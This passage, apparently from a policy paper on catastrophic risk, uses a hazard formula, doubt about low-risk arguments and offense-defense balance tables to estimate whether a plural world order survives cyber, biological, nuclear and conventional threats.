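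Multiplying averages can also give the wrong number. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, had already criticized American agencies for using the three-part formula to set priorities, and he and Brown add that the formula omits correlations among its parts. Suppose that one year defenses are lax, and attackers make 10 attempts and succeed in half. The next year defenses are tight, only a tenth of attempts would succeed, and nobody tries. Attempts average 5 a year and the chance of success averages 0.3, which suggests 1.5 successes a year. The true average is 2.5, because attackers make their attempts when defenses are lax.

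In Varian's simple model of attack and defense, the outcome depends on what each side's effort costs relative to what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep him away. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to work as hard as it can. An attacker who wants only mass death places an enormous value on success, so even high costs may not deter him.

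Finally, attack rates change as skills and tools spread. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report that training an image-recognition program to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They argue that as costs fall, more people can build models with dangerous abilities. The biggest developers usually reach those abilities first and can use the time to build defenses, but Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work where offense has a great advantage, as it may in biotechnology. If the biological hazard starts at 0.002 and grows by 2 percent a year, the chance of lasting a century drops from 0.82 to a little over half.

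### Doubt about a ceiling

The hardest number to estimate is q for a domain that seems unable to cause ruin. Setting it to zero assumes that the argument for a low ceiling is certainly right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

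P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe happening if it is, the real probability is just over one in a million. Nearly all of that probability, which is about a thousand times the report's figure, comes from the possibility of error.

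A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is a modest estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that medical journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all editors were as careful as those at the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. The error may be in the theory, in how people apply it or in the arithmetic.

Suppose an analyst uses repair times to argue that no cyberattack can pass the ruin threshold. Suppose also that the argument has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed and that, if it is flawed, 1 in 1,000 successful attacks would be ruinous. The formula then puts the chance that a successful attack is ruinous at 0 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. This is the same figure as in the example with a hazard of 0.012.

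But the argument is either sound for every attack or flawed for every attack, so this 1 in 100,000 should not be put into the hazard formula and compounded for a century. If the argument is sound, which has probability 0.99, cyber adds nothing to the hazard and the chance of lasting a century is 0.82. If it is flawed, there would be about one ruinous cyberattack a year, and the order would almost certainly end within a decade. The overall chance of lasting a century is therefore about 0.99 × 0.82 = 0.81, compared with 0.30 if each attack had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of being ruinous.

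Experience also rules out large errors of this kind. If 1 success in 1,000 were ruinous, the chance of getting through ten years with 1,000 successes a year would be less than 1 in 20,000. A smaller error could go unnoticed, since a true figure of 1 in 100,000 would leave a 78 percent chance of 25 years without ruin. Someone who gives that figure a 1 in 4 chance of being true, and otherwise trusts the low ceiling, should put the chance of lasting a century at 0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.69. Doubt about the ceiling therefore lowers the estimate, but by much less than the first calculation suggests.

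Ord and colleagues add that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If two independent arguments for a low ceiling on cyber damage each have a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1 in 10,000. Real arguments are seldom so independent. For example, the record of past losses and the speed of past repairs both come from years when undamaged places could supply technicians and spare parts.

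### Convenient weights and false precision

People can choose weights to fit a conclusion they already hold. Moving 0.05 of the weight from conventional war to biology lowers the weighted mean from 1.10 to 0.89, so a hardly noticeable change reverses the verdict. The hazard formula has no weights, but people can choose its q's almost as freely.

One safeguard is to publish the value at which the conclusion changes, so that people can argue about whether the true figure is higher or lower. In the example, cyber contributes as much as biology when its q is 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 500,000. If 27 years with 1,000 successes a year have passed without ruin, a q much above 1 in 9,000 is unlikely, because at that level the chance of such a record would already be only 5 percent. Between 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 500,000, history can't settle the question, so people have to argue about how repairs could fail.

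A related complaint is that focusing on the worst case makes people forget how unlikely it is. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* accuses American officials of this "probability neglect" in the decade after September 11, 2001, when extra spending on domestic security exceeded $1 trillion. The complaint is fair when applied to taking the minimum over domains that can cause ruin, because that rule treats a domain where a ruinous attack comes once in a million years the same as one where it comes every decade. It applies less to the hazard formula, which multiplies the chance of ruin by the frequency of attacks.

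The formula can't predict whether a world order will last, because its inputs are too uncertain. If the number of successful biological attacks a year could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.2, and the chance of ruin from each anywhere from 0.01 to 0.3, then the chance of lasting a century is somewhere between 99.8 percent and 0.2 percent. Even whether attack or defense has the advantage may be unclear. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, thinks there is no single answer to which side AI will favor in cyber, because the two sides have too many different goals and too many ways to reach them.

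*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that a government often has to choose before it has good numbers, and that doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Another objection is that anyone could then block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. The paper answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Where q really is tiny, the hazard deserves negligible spending, because ruin has a finite weight.

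Rough numbers can be good enough for a decision. Brown and Cox recommend listing the probabilities consistent with what the defender knows and choosing the measure that does best in the worst of those cases. Suppose a country can afford one of three measures. Respirators would halve q in biology, better network security would halve the number of cyber successes, and stockpiles and spare capacity would halve q in both domains. The experts disagree on whether q in cyber is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million.

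| Measure | Hazard if cyber q is 1 in 100,000 | Hazard if cyber q is 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.012 | 0.00210 |
| Respirators | 0.011 | 0.00110 |
| Network security | 0.007 | 0.00205 |
| Stores and spare capacity | 0.006 | 0.00105 |

Stores and spare capacity are the best option in both columns, so the government can act before the experts agree. This result depends on the generous assumption that one budget could halve q in both domains. If it could lower q by only a quarter, network security would be better in one column and respirators in the other, and the experts' disagreement would matter again.

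### From a hazard to a defense

A government can work backwards from the risk it is willing to accept. A total hazard of 0.001 a year gives the plural order about a 90 percent chance of lasting a century. Domains that share this allowance each get only part of it. If a single domain used all of it, the limit would be 0.001/q successful attacks a year, where q is the chance that a successful attack ends the plural order. That is one attack a century if q is 1 in 10, and 100 a year if q is 1 in 100,000.

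The balance needed to keep successes below this limit depends on the attackers' resources. If an attacker has resources A and the defender has resources D, the attack fails when the balance b is above A/D. To stop an attacker with equal resources, b therefore has to be above 1.

Defense can hold against a small group at a far lower b. If a government spends $10 billion on protection against epidemics and b is 0.01, an attacker needs more than $100 million to succeed. A cult with $5 million would therefore fail, even though the domain is heavily offense-dominant. If new tools lower b to 0.0001, $1 million is enough and the cult can succeed.

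The table gives the conditions for each domain and goal. "Defense must win" means that b must exceed A/D for the attackers who would try. If they include a power as rich as the defender, b must exceed 1.

| Domain and attacker's goal | Defense must win if | Offense can keep the advantage if |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber: disrupting a society | Attacks come faster than crews can repair the damage, or destroy equipment that takes longer to replace than stocks last | Crews restore essential services before stocks run out, and undamaged regions can help |
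| Cyber: disabling nuclear command or armed forces | A rival could disarm or occupy the victim during the outage | Backup channels work long enough for the victim to retaliate |
| Biological: starting a contagious epidemic | People who don't fear retaliation can cause one that might pass the ruin threshold | Only a few identifiable governments can do it and all would suffer from it, or resilience keeps q very low |
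| Biological: poisoning people with an agent that doesn't spread | Attackers could hit most of the powers at once | Attacks stay local and the rest of the country can send help |
| Nuclear: destroying cities | Some attackers are anonymous or have nothing to lose, or false alarms are frequent | Nuclear powers are few and known, and each can retaliate after a first strike |
| Nuclear: destroying the victim's nuclear forces | The victim relies on retaliation for its safety | Another power would reliably retaliate on the victim's behalf |
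| Conventional: conquering and holding the other powers | A conqueror could hold what it took, and neither nuclear weapons nor allies would deter it | Retaliation or an opposing alliance would make conquest a bad bargain |
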